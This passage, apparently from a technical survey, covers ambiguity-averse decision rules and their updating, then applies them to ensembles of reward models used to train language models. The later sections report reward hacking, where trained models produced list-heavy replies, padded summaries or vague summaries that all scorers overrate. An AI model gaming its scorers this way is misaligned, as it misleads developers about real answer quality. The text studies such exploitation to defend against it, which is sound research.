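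The theorem is also limited to showing that a rule fails in some problem, not in all of them. It covers only problems with independent uncertainty in different states and no gaps in the range of possible probabilities. These restrictions strengthen the negative result, because a rule has to work in fewer problems to pass. Benyamine and colleagues also prove that using one rule for whole plans and a different one for single steps doesn't help.

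Besides enlarging the state, they suggest two ways to get around the result. A designer can skip backward planning and improve a policy directly, for example by gradient ascent on its overall smooth value. But the best policy may depend on the whole history, which makes it hard to represent. Alternatively, the designer can apply the rule at each step to the value of the next step, and define a plan's value as the nested result. Dynamic programming then works by construction, but a plan's value no longer depends only on what the plan is worth under each model.

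### Sets of models that fit the timetable

An agent is *time-consistent* if it later wants to carry out the plan it chose at the start. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024) study when an agent can be time-consistent while ignoring payoffs in situations that can no longer arise. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had answered this question for maxmin in 2003. The agent's set of models must be *rectangular*, which means that if the agent will learn whether event E₁ or E₂ has happened, the set contains every combination of a probability for E₁ from some range, a model of what happens within E₁, and a model of what happens within E₂.

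Ellsberg's urn doesn't satisfy this when the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. The probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" can each be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, but their product must be 1/3, so one determines the other.

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) describes the usual remedy, which is to add the missing combinations to the set. In the urn, this makes the agent consistent, but only by discarding the one fact it knew for certain, that exactly a third of the balls are red. The enlarged set gives red a probability anywhere from 1/9 to 1. The worst-case probability of "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. The agent therefore plans from the start to bet on red, as it would after the news, and no longer switches.

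The smooth rule is even more restricted. Savochkin and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, a smooth agent with strictly concave φ has both properties in only three cases. In the first, the agent faces no ambiguity about which event will happen. In the second, no ambiguity remains once it learns which event happened. In the third, φ is exponential and the model weights follow a special pattern.

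An earlier version of the paper, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), gives an example of this pattern. The event E₁ contains two states and has probability 1/3 or 2/3. If E₁ has probability 1/3, the chance of the first state given E₁ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. If E₁ has probability 2/3, that chance must be 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is the distribution of the average of two independent draws from the first case. Doubling the probability of E₁ doubles the stakes within it, which would make an exponential agent more cautious, but the smaller disagreement within E₁ exactly offsets this. It is hard to see why real beliefs would have this form.

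### Changing the weights to protect the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff's alternative, which lets the original plan influence the update, also has a version for the smooth rule. After event E, their rule makes model i's new weight proportional to

μ_i · p_i(E) · φ′(V_i) / φ′(V_i given E)

Here V_i is the value of the original plan under model i, and "V_i given E" is its value after the news. The first two factors come from Bayes' rule, and the ratio of slopes corrects for the change in the agent's exposure.

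In Ellsberg's urn at λ = 4, news that the ball isn't yellow made the smooth agent abandon its planned bet on black. This rule replaces the Bayesian weights of 0.25 on "no black balls" and 0.75 on "no yellow balls" with 0.02 and 0.98. Black then has a smooth value of 0.60 and red 0.34, so the agent keeps to its plan. But it now nearly ignores the "no black balls" model, and with another plan it would have drawn a different conclusion from the same news. Achieving consistency this way is worrying in an agent that should be alert to dissenting models.

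### The recursive smooth rule

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, take the nested approach. Their agent first finds the smooth values C₁ and C₂ of its position after each possible piece of news, and then applies the smooth rule again to the chance of each:

C₀ = φ⁻¹( Σ_i μ_i · φ( p_i(E₁) · C₁ + p_i(E₂) · C₂ ) )

With more than two periods, the agent repeats this step backward from the last period. The agent's choices are time-consistent because anything that raises C₁ also raises C₀, provided E₁ has positive probability under some model with positive weight. The best choice after the news was therefore also the best before it, and the agent can use dynamic programming with any increasing φ.

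Under the recursive rule, a plan's value no longer depends only on its value under each model. The bet on "black or yellow" is worth 0.67 under both models and so under the ordinary smooth rule. If the agent will learn partway through whether the ball is yellow, the recursive rule at λ = 4 values the bet at only 0.44, because the chance of yellow and the chance of black after "not yellow" are both ambiguous when the agent considers them separately. The agent would therefore choose a sure 0.5 over the bet, although the bet is worth more under both models, which can never happen under the ordinary smooth rule.

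The agent still dislikes information. With the news, its best plan is to bet on red, which has a recursive value of 0.53. Without the news, it can bet on black, which has a value of 0.67, so it would give up 0.14 to avoid the news. Its choices are consistent under a given schedule of news, but that consistency does not extend to choosing between schedules.

The recursive rule can also be too lenient. Suppose the results of the hundred bets are so noisy that the weights barely change. With exponential φ, each bet adds the same amount to the plan's value, so the whole series has a value of about 0.03 and the agent plans to take every bet. That total would be correct under the ordinary smooth rule if the model were redrawn for each bet, since the tenth model would then apply about ten times instead of a hundred. When one model is right throughout, the nested calculation doesn't account for the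 losses all coming together. A designer can't use this rule to make the 2.30 ceiling hold for a series of actions.

Nesting also affects the choice of φ. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, recursive preferences must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, the property that led to the exponential form. This holds even when the agent learns.

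### Updating an alpha-maxmin agent

The most obvious way to update a set of models is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately. This creates an extra difficulty for alpha-maxmin. Different combinations of α and a model set can produce the same choices, but Frick and colleagues show that these combinations can lead to different choices as soon as news arrives.

Their example has three states, and the second and third are equally likely under every model. Before any news, the two descriptions of the agent in the table lead to the same choices. Now the agent learns that state 3 hasn't happened:

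| | α = 3/4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 before the news | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Value of a bet on state 1 before the news | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of state 1 after the news | 2/7 to 10/11 | 1/2 to 4/5 |
| Value of a bet on state 1 after the news | 0.44 | 0.50 |

After the news, the first agent chooses a sure 0.47 over the bet, and the second chooses the bet. An observer who had watched every earlier choice couldn't have predicted which option either agent would choose. Bayes' rule divides each model's probabilities by the news's probability under that model, which stretches the two ranges by different amounts.

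The repair uses the ranking of uncontroversial comparisons, which follows unanimity and so determines the model set. Frick and colleagues add a condition that links this ranking, before the news, to the agent's choices afterwards. Suppose two actions differ only if event E happens, and one has both more security and more potential when the agent considers only outcomes in E. The agent must then rank that action at least as high after learning that E has happened. This condition and standard assumptions together hold exactly when the agent updates every model in the set by Bayes' rule and applies alpha-maxmin to the updated set.

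The condition does not determine the new α, so an agent could become more pessimistic after surprising news unless a further condition keeps α the same. A designer who has written down both the set and α can apply the rule, but two settings that performed identically in tests without learning may behave differently in use.

Updating in this way also doesn't guarantee consistency. Frick and colleagues cite a result by Beissner and others that a rectangular set, which is enough for consistency under maxmin, isn't generally enough under alpha-maxmin. The prize behind the gate is an example, since its models allow every combination of the two chances.

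### How fast caution fades

As data concentrate the smooth agent's weights on one model, the agent becomes less cautious even though λ stays the same. Suppose a bet pays 1 unit if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, and the agent has seen N tosses, about half of them heads. If the agent began with equal weight on every bias, the variance of the bet's value across models is about 1/(4N). At λ = 4, the smooth rule subtracts an amount roughly proportional to 1/N from the bet's value, about 0.005 after 100 tosses and about 0.00005 after 10,000.

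Under other cautious rules, caution fades more slowly. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study a nested criterion in which the agent redraws the model at each step and averages only over the worst part of its model weight, such as the worst tenth. They prove that this criterion tends to undervalue a policy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For the coin, averaging over the worst tenth lowers the bet's value by about 0.09 after 100 tosses and 0.009 after 10,000.

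Their formula also shows how much protection this pessimism gives. The gap is about 0.8 standard errors if the agent averages over the worst half of its models, 1.8 for the worst tenth, and 2.7 for the worst hundredth. The data add random error of similar size, so the cautious value can still be too high. In a one-step decision with a large sample, this happens about 21 percent of the time when the agent averages over the worst half and 4 percent when it averages over the worst tenth.

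An alpha-maxmin agent stays as cautious as it was at the start if its set contains fixed models and it never drops any. If the set instead contains different starting weights for two models of a coin, the agent can learn. Suppose the weight on the first model could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the evidence is then a thousand times as likely under that model as under the second. The range shrinks to between 0.991 and 0.9999, so α hardly matters. But this approach requires the designer to specify a range of weights, and the rule was supposed to avoid the need for weights.

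### An agent too cautious to learn

All of this assumes that the agent keeps getting new data. Wang and Zhou assume that the number of observations grows proportionally for every state under the policy in question. An agent that refuses an action may never observe the action's effects, and so may never resolve the doubt that led it to refuse.

Suppose an action is worth 1 under nine models and −3 under the tenth. A smooth agent with λ = 1 refuses it, and if the tenth model is wrong, the agent gives up a gain of 1 at every opportunity. A smaller trial may solve this problem. At a tenth of the scale, the action is worth 0.1 or −0.3, and the smooth agent accepts it. Once the results are about 3.4 times as likely under the other models as under the tenth, the tenth model's weight falls to 3.2 percent and the agent accepts the action at full scale. An alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.75 refuses the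 trial too, because scaling all the payoffs equally doesn't change whether it accepts an action. This is a practical advantage of the smooth rule, provided small trials are possible and the agent keeps track of how much it could lose on them in total.

Another approach is to change the agent's attitude on purpose. In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) rank actions by a quantile of their value across the weighted models. They start with a low quantile, which makes the agent cautious while it has little data, and raise it later, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried. They prove that the agent's expected total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the shortfall per step goes to 0. They also criticise the earlier method of Wang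 and Zhou because its performance guarantee relies on an exploration bonus that is largest at the start, when the agent knows least.

The schedule suits problems where mistakes are tolerable, such as managing stock in a warehouse. Song and colleagues distinguish their problem from safe exploration, in which some actions are harmful in themselves and not merely uncertain. An agent that becomes more optimistic about whatever it has tried least will eventually try the actions that only a minority of models predicted would be harmful. If one of those actions does irreversible harm, the evidence comes too late to be useful. For such actions, the designer needs a limit that doesn't relax with time, or a source of evidence other than the agent's own attempts.

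## Evidence from ensembles of learned reward models

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's comparisons of answers to estimate how good each answer is. Training pushes the language model towards the answers that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls and then falls. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *overoptimization*.

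One defense is to train several reward models, or *scorers*, and combine their scores. Each answer is an action, and each scorer gives it one value. The decision rules still apply, even though a scorer isn't a probability distribution over what may happen, because they only need a list of values. This test is harder than most decision problems because training searches for answers with a high combined score, and so finds the weak points of whatever rule combines the scores.

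### Five scorers and a gold standard

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this defense. Because human judgments are expensive, it used a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaces human judges. The gold model picked the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. The study then trained five much smaller reward models on those choices, varying only the random seed. In one version, 25 percent of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

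Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean, which is averaging with equal weights
- the minimum, which is maxmin
- the mean minus c times the variance of the scores, where c is a number the designer chooses

They applied each rule in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers (up to 12,500), and the system returns the one with the highest combined score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes over 3,000 training steps.

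With best-of-n selection, all three rules beat the average single scorer, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the final differences between the rules were small. With noisy labels and scorers of 44 million parameters, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single scorers 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for the minimum and 58.2 percent for the variance penalty.

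Cautious rules helped more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest scorers and noisy labels, training on the mean score beat training on a single scorer in only 50.8 percent of comparisons, while training on the minimum did so in 57.9 percent and training with the variance penalty in 59.0 percent. Disagreement among the scorers grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean but only about 20 percent under the variance penalty, which suggests that training on the mean produced answers that some scorers overrated.

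In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules eliminated overoptimization only when Coste and colleagues added a small *drift penalty*, which lowers the language model's reward as it moves away from its original behavior, measured by relative entropy. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough with either cautious rule. With a single scorer, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

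Coste and colleagues argue for using the minimum score because it can't overrate an answer as long as at least one scorer doesn't. No single scorer has to be correct on every answer, since the one that doesn't overrate can differ from answer to answer. But if all the scorers overrate the same answer, the minimum does too.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three separate final layers and took the minimum of the three outputs. This worked about as well as taking the minimum over three full reward models and needed much less memory. The result also suggests that separately trained copies of the same network may add little variety.

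### Answers that every scorer overrates

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much variety among an ensemble's members matters. Large networks first learn from general text (pretraining) and then from data for a particular task (fine-tuning). The team pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each network five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models of each size per task. They could then compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

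The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more in which answer they rated best. When two of the largest models scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the same summary the top score 43 percent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26 percent if they didn't.

The following table shows how often answers chosen by best-of-n selection beat the language model's ordinary answers, according to a larger scorer. The ensembles contain five scorers with different pretraining.

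| Rule | Summaries, smallest scorers | Summaries, largest scorers | Assistant's replies, largest scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scorer | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smallest reward models and slightly worse with the largest. In some of the reinforcement learning runs, variety among the reward models made a bigger difference than the choice of rule. For the assistant's replies, with the smallest reward models and a weak drift penalty, the final quality score was −0.35 with a single reward model and 0.04 with the mean of five that shared their pretraining. When their pretraining differed, the score was 1.22 with the mean and 0.64 with the more cautious rule, the mean minus the standard deviation.

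The larger scorer was trained on the same data as the scorers it evaluated, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also ran an evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those data. This evaluation confirmed that ensembles help but also revealed more reward hacking.

After an assistant was trained on the mean score of five reward models, about half of its replies were lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. When a model was trained to write factually accurate summaries, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

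Training on a single reward model from the ensemble generally had the same effects. Lists were a partial exception. Their share rose to about half with only three of the five models, so a stricter rule might have reduced them somewhat. But every model gave higher scores to the short, vague summaries, and no rule that depends on disagreement can prevent a change that all the models reward. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far outside the preference data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

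Their study also dealt with a problem for cautious rules. Scorers learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a scorer's scores for one prompt doesn't change how well they fit the data. But it can change which answer a cautious rule picks. Suppose scorer 1 gives answers A and B scores of 2.5 and 1, and scorer 2 gives them 0 and 1. B has the higher minimum. Adding 10 to both of scorer 2's scores gives A the higher minimum, although neither scorer's ranking changes. A has the higher mean in both cases. Under the exponential smooth rule, adding a constant k to one scorer's scores has the same effect as multiplying its weight by exp(−λk).

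Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by training each scorer to keep the sum of its two scores in every comparison close to 0. A designer could also take each scorer's score for an answer and subtract its score for a default answer, just as an agent can measure gains over a default under each model.

### The exact formula behind the variance penalty

Hahami and colleagues show how the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are related. They replace the single score r with a probability distribution over possible scores, such as one that gives each scorer in an ensemble equal weight. An adversary may then change this distribution but pays β per unit of relative entropy. As with the reweighting of models, the value that remains is

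−β · ln E[exp(−r/β)]

This is the exponential smooth rule with β = 1/λ, so it approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β goes to zero.

Expanding the formula for large β gives

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ is the mean of the scores, σ² is their variance, and κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. The variance penalty keeps only the first two terms, so c = 1/(2β). This is exact if the scores follow a bell curve, because all the later terms are then 0.

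Suppose eight of ten scorers give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 0.1, the exact value is

−0.1 · ln( 0.8 · e⁻¹⁰ + 0.2 · e¹⁰ ) ≈ −0.84

The variance penalty gives 0.6 − 0.64/0.2 = −2.6, although no scorer rates the answer below −1. At other values of β, the two formulas give:

| β | λ | Exact smooth value | Mean with variance penalty |
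|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 5 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

The variance penalty is too lenient at moderate levels of caution and too harsh at high ones. For β between about 0.53 and 0.72, it accepts this answer over a default worth 0, but the exact rule rejects it. The leniency comes from omitting κ₃, which is negative here because the two lowest scores are far below the rest.

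The more serious fault, noted earlier, is that the variance penalty can reject an answer that every scorer prefers, even when the scores are modest. Suppose c = 1 and two scorers give an answer 0.1 and 3.1. The mean is 1.6 and the variance is 2.25, so the penalized score is −0.65, and the answer loses to one that both scorers rate at 0. The exact smooth rule with the same coefficient (λ = 2) gives the better answer 0.45, and alpha-maxmin with α = 0.75 gives it 0.85. Neither rule can do this at any setting, because raising a score never lowers the result.

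The cause is easy to find. If one score R_i rises slightly, the penalized score changes at the rate

(1/K) · [ 1 − 2c · (R_i − μ) ]

where K is the number of scorers. The rate is negative when R_i is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. At c = 1, an answer is penalized for any further improvement according to a scorer that already rates it more than 0.5 above the mean. In training, this would give the language model a reason to make such an answer worse. Subtracting the standard deviation can cause the same problem. If four scorers give an answer 0.1 and a fifth gives it 5.1, the mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the combined score is −0.9.

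Coste and colleagues still got good results with the variance penalty. They found that c = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n selection, and at that setting the fault appears only when a score is more than 1 above the mean. The penalty may also have kept the language model away from answers on which the reward models disagreed that much.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles. They treat the scorers as a sample from a wider distribution, whose exact shape is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. With five scorers, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 percent. If the wider distribution is a bell curve, it includes scores below the lowest of the five, so the exact formula would be too optimistic if applied to those five alone. This argument is reasonable when scores vary smoothly around a mean. It is much weaker when they fall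 into two groups, as in the example with ten scorers, and it doesn't address the penalty's rejection of an answer that every scorer prefers.

They also suggest using the coefficient of the drift penalty as β, which leaves one fewer setting to choose, although they note that the two play different roles. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the exact value for ten scorers would be at most 0.023 above the minimum, and c would be 50 instead of 0.5. Setting λ from a tolerable loss makes more sense, because how far a language model may drift has little to do with how much harm an answer may do.

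The paper also shows that uncertainty alone doesn't imply caution. With a single scorer, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales. Averaging this factor over the uncertain scores gives the value β · ln E[exp(r/β)], which is higher than the mean whenever the scorers disagree. In the example with ten scorers at β = 0.1, this optimistic formula gives 0.98 and the pessimistic one gives −0.84. The reason to choose the pessimistic formula is that training tends to exploit errors in the scores. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how the exact rule would perform in training.

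Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues tried alpha-maxmin. It looks like a poor choice for combining reward models, because a single model that badly overrates an answer can outweigh all the others.

### An error that the scores can't reveal

All these rules use nothing but the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the scorers share. They write the score that scorer j gives to an answer as the answer's true quality plus an error:

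r_j = q + e_j

(They also allow each scorer a constant offset for each prompt.) Adding any amount h to the answer's quality and subtracting h from every scorer's error leaves all the scores the same. If five scorers give answer A a 2 and answer B a 1, A may really be better by 1, or it may be worse by 2, with every scorer overrating it by 3 because it is in list form. The scores are identical in both cases, so the mean, the minimum and the smooth rule must each give the same result.

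Disagreement among the scorers doesn't help. Suppose each error has variance σ² and any two scorers' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the mean of J scorers then has variance

σ² · [ 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J ]

and the expected variance among the scores is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

As ρ approaches 1, the disagreement disappears, but the mean's error becomes as large as a single scorer's. The variance penalty therefore depends only on the part of the error that averaging already reduces. At ρ = 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance to 0.6σ², and adding more scorers cannot reduce it below 0.5σ².

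Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, under their assumptions, training on the mean of n scorers approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n. This can happen only if the scorers' errors cancel out as n grows, and errors that the scorers share don't cancel out.

### How search makes errors larger

A scorer with small errors on typical answers can still be badly wrong about the answer it ranks highest, because a high rank is partly due to a favorable error. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much this matters when a system picks the best of K candidates. Let z_k be the error of the mean score for candidate k, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. For any positive number t, the largest of the errors satisfies

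exp(t · max z_k) ≤ Σ_k exp(t · z_k)

because the sum includes the largest term. Under the assumption, each term on the right has an expected value of at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

E[max z_k] ≤ (ln K)/t + t·v/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals

√(2v · ln K)

This also limits how much the mean score overrates the chosen answer on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The chosen answer's expected quality is below the best candidate's by at most twice that limit.

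With v = 1, the limit is 2.15 for 10 candidates, 3.03 for 100 and 4.34 for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used. For independent, normally distributed errors, the true average is somewhat lower, about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100, but it grows at the same rate when there are many candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this growth rate to analyze best-of-n selection and proves that a correctly set pessimistic rule can do strictly better than selecting by score alone.

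Larger ensembles only partly offset this. At ρ = 0.5, the limit for 100 candidates is 3.03 with one scorer, 2.35 with five and 2.15 with infinitely many. The last figure is the same as the limit for one scorer and 10 candidates, so a tenfold increase in candidates can cancel the benefit of adding any number of scorers.

The calculation covers selection from a finite list. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved given the search's history. They point out that this condition can fail in reinforcement learning, where the language model keeps moving towards answers outside the scorers' training data.

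### Why unanimity doesn't escape

Unanimity protects an agent only if the true model is in the set. For an ensemble of reward models, the corresponding requirement is that at least one scores a bad answer low enough to reject it, which is less likely when the models share errors.

Suppose 100 candidate answers are each truly worth −1, the default is worth 0, and five scorers must all approve an answer before the system uses it. Each scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, all five scorers approve a given answer about once in 10,000 times, so the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is about 1 percent. If the correlation between any two scorers' errors is 0.5, all five approve a given answer about 1.5 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one passes is about 78 percent.

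Real judges are correlated to a similar degree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. 100 people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

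All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Unanimous judgments were therefore 90.9 percent accurate, whereas unanimous judgments from independent judges of the same quality would have been about 99.99 percent accurate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges supplied only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on three tasks of this kind. Nobody was trying to fool the judges in these studies, and a language model trained to win their approval would probably produce more cases where they are all wrong.

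Training scorers on different data can make their errors less alike. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into separate parts and train a copy of the language model on each. Their system then, roughly, gives each answer the lowest probability that any copy gives it and rescales the results so they sum to one. An answer is likely only if every copy makes it fairly likely. When the copies disagree, the system may have to generate and discard many answers before returning one.

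For a finite list of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove that this method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. On models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, it also beat ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. This is good evidence for a cautious ensemble, although the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having several copies from the benefit of taking the minimum. Splitting the data can't remove a bias that runs through all of it, such as annotators' preference for longer answers.

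Afrin and Shihab's own test shows that the choice of rule may matter little when scorers share errors. For each of 120 school math problems, five scorers rated 32 answers written by a small language model that was rarely right. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer to 12 problems. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each, and using the best single scorer gave 9. A perfect selector would have found correct answers to 44. The test is too small to rank the rules, but they all failed on most of the problems that had a correct answer available.

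To detect a shared error, a designer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human checks or a program that verifies answers. If a check is noisy, subtracting its mistaken quality estimate from every score makes all the scorers seem to share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks can solve this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the scorers' errors. The noise then averages out when the designer compares errors measured with one check against errors measured with the other. But when they applied this method to real math problems to calculate a guaranteed limit, 80 pairs of answers were far too few for a useful result. They estimate that a useful result would take about 100,000 pairs.

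### Caution in an earlier stage of training

In all these studies, the caution is in the rule that combines the scores. A developer can also be cautious earlier, by keeping the language model close to its starting point when it first learns from preference data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this early caution can make later reward hacking worse.

One study used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter language model at three levels of conservatism. It then trained each version further on math problems, using the mean score of three smaller reward models as the reward, and compared this score with the share of correct answers. It measured damage by adding up the gap between score and accuracy over time, counting only periods when the score had risen more than the accuracy. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism, 43.0 at the middle and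 145.8 at the highest.

The design can't support a firm conclusion. It tested only three levels of conservatism, with no repeated runs reported, and three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The drift penalty in the later stage also rose with conservatism, so two things changed at once. The damage measure divides by starting values and seems unstable, since the gap fell to about −3 million in one run, which suggests a starting value close to 0.

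The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes the language model's answers less varied, so later training has fewer ways to improve other than exploiting the scorers. But the measured variety was almost the same at all three levels of conservatism, and the proof in their appendix implies that variety should rise with conservatism.

The hypothesis may still be right, and it deserves a larger experiment that changes only the first stage. It wouldn't count against the minimum or the smooth rule, because the later training used the plain mean of the scores. But it gives developers a reason to test for reward hacking again after each stage of training, even if the first stage was cautious.
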